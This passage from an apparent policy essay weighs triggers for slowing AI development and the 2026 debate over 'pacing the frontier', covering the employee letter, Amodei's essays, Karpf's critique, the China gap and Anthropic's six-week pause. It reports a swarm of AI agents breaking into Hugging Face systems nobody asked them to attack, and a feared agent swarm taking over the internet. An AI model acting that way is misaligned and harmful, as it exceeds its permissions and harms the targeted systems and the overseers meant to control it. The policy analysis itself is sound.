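| Watch each dangerous ability separately | Year 1 | Abilities that nobody listed and dangerous combinations |

Waiting for AGI works worst because the AI is dangerous before it qualifies as AGI. Its poor planning keeps it from qualifying, but a criminal who uses it can do the planning. The rule also depends on someone declaring that AGI has arrived, and as *AGI is not a milestone* argues, people would probably dispute that declaration.

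Watching for automated research fails here because dangerous hacking ability could come first. It still makes more sense, since faster research could bring every other danger forward. Any other single trigger can fail in a similar way. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree not to go beyond a set score on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, until their safety monitoring catches up. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* reports that he conceded perplexity doesn't directly track the tasks people care about. Training in reasoning can also make a model more capable without changing its score, so a model could become a superhuman hacker without reaching the agreed limit.

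With separate triggers, planners can match the response to the danger. In year 1 they could restrict access to the AI and repair vulnerable software without stopping work on medicine or education. But they need a measure of the danger. An AI's score on hacking tests isn't enough, because defenders can use the same skill to find flaws first. Narayanan would measure the balance between automated attack and automated defence. He points to the Cyber Grand Challenge, a two-year US government contest in which AI systems attacked and defended computers in seconds. It ended in 2016, and as far as he knew nobody had repeated it.

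A list of dangerous abilities will also have gaps. In December 2026, three US government bodies issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity, and a group of large technology companies joined the government in urging a rapid move to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The details were still unclear when the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described these events in *AI #197*, but he took them as a warning that AI will gain abilities nobody had planned for. The list can also miss what hundreds of AI agents can do together, because a test of one agent may not reveal it.

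The best of these rules is to watch each ability separately and include AI research as one of them. In the example, planners would then respond to hacking in year 1 and to accelerating research in year 3. They would have to run more tests and deal with more false alarms, and they would still need money and staff in reserve for dangers that nobody had listed.

### The argument that the window is now

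In July 2026, over a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that companies could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. Because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of progress.

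Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the employees were asking for preparation, not an immediate slowdown. If the tools take years to build, governments need to start before they know whether they will use them. The same reasoning about delays supports early work on treaties. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use "pacing" to mean controlling when companies develop AI above a stated level of ability.

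Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and called for slower progress now. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also cited the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

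Public measurements don't yet confirm his first reason, because Epoch AI's index has risen at a steady rate since late 2024. His second reason doesn't depend on acceleration. If companies can't control the agents they already have, even steady progress will give them more dangerous ones. Pachocki, quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), similarly argued that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

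Amodei also argues that a delay would be more useful now than in 2023. Models then were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so he compares studying their risks to learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models show the problems that researchers need to study. He thinks even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the danger, if companies used the time for safety work.

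His plan begins by placing outside evaluators in each company with the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI development, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Much of the opposition concerns who would be in charge. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks Amodei is sincere but argues that his plan lets the industry regulate itself in ways that benefit Anthropic. Amodei cites the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent for his evaluators. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there only because the government requires them. He adds that evaluators who earned a fifth as much as the company's employees working beside them would eventually apply for jobs there. This is a strong objection to voluntary oversight, but it doesn't show that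 the current pace is safe. Karpf himself wants tougher government enforcement.

Amodei's follow-up essay of November 30 partly answers him by calling for federal law. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's proposals, which include independent testing focused on biology, cybersecurity and loss of control, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. This combination resembles having separate triggers for dangerous abilities, with an extra one for AI research.

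Governments may refuse to slow AI development. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto doubted that a slowdown would happen, because President Trump had rejected the idea and China had dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook". Many people also fear that China would overtake the United States if American companies slowed down.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes that fear. It estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait longer for models to copy, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead, though probably not eliminate it. These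 estimates would be too optimistic if Chinese companies depended less on American work than they appear to.

Slowing down also has drawbacks. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so on his estimate, a delay of a year or two could lead to many deaths that faster progress would have prevented. Ilya Sutskever signed the employees' letter but warned, in a comment on a later copy of *Pacing the Frontier*, that pacing works only if it is international and that "a bad implementation can make things worse". Narayanan had told Cotra that pausing AI was one of the least effective ways to reduce the risk of bioterrorism, and that governments would lose legitimacy if they restricted people's freedom over speculative dangers.

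Anthropic has since slowed down slightly on its own. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), it postponed the main training run for its next flagship model from November to January and moved dozens of engineers to safety, security and related work. Smaller research projects continued. The company promised to delay for at least six weeks, about a ninth of the shorter delay Amodei had hoped for.
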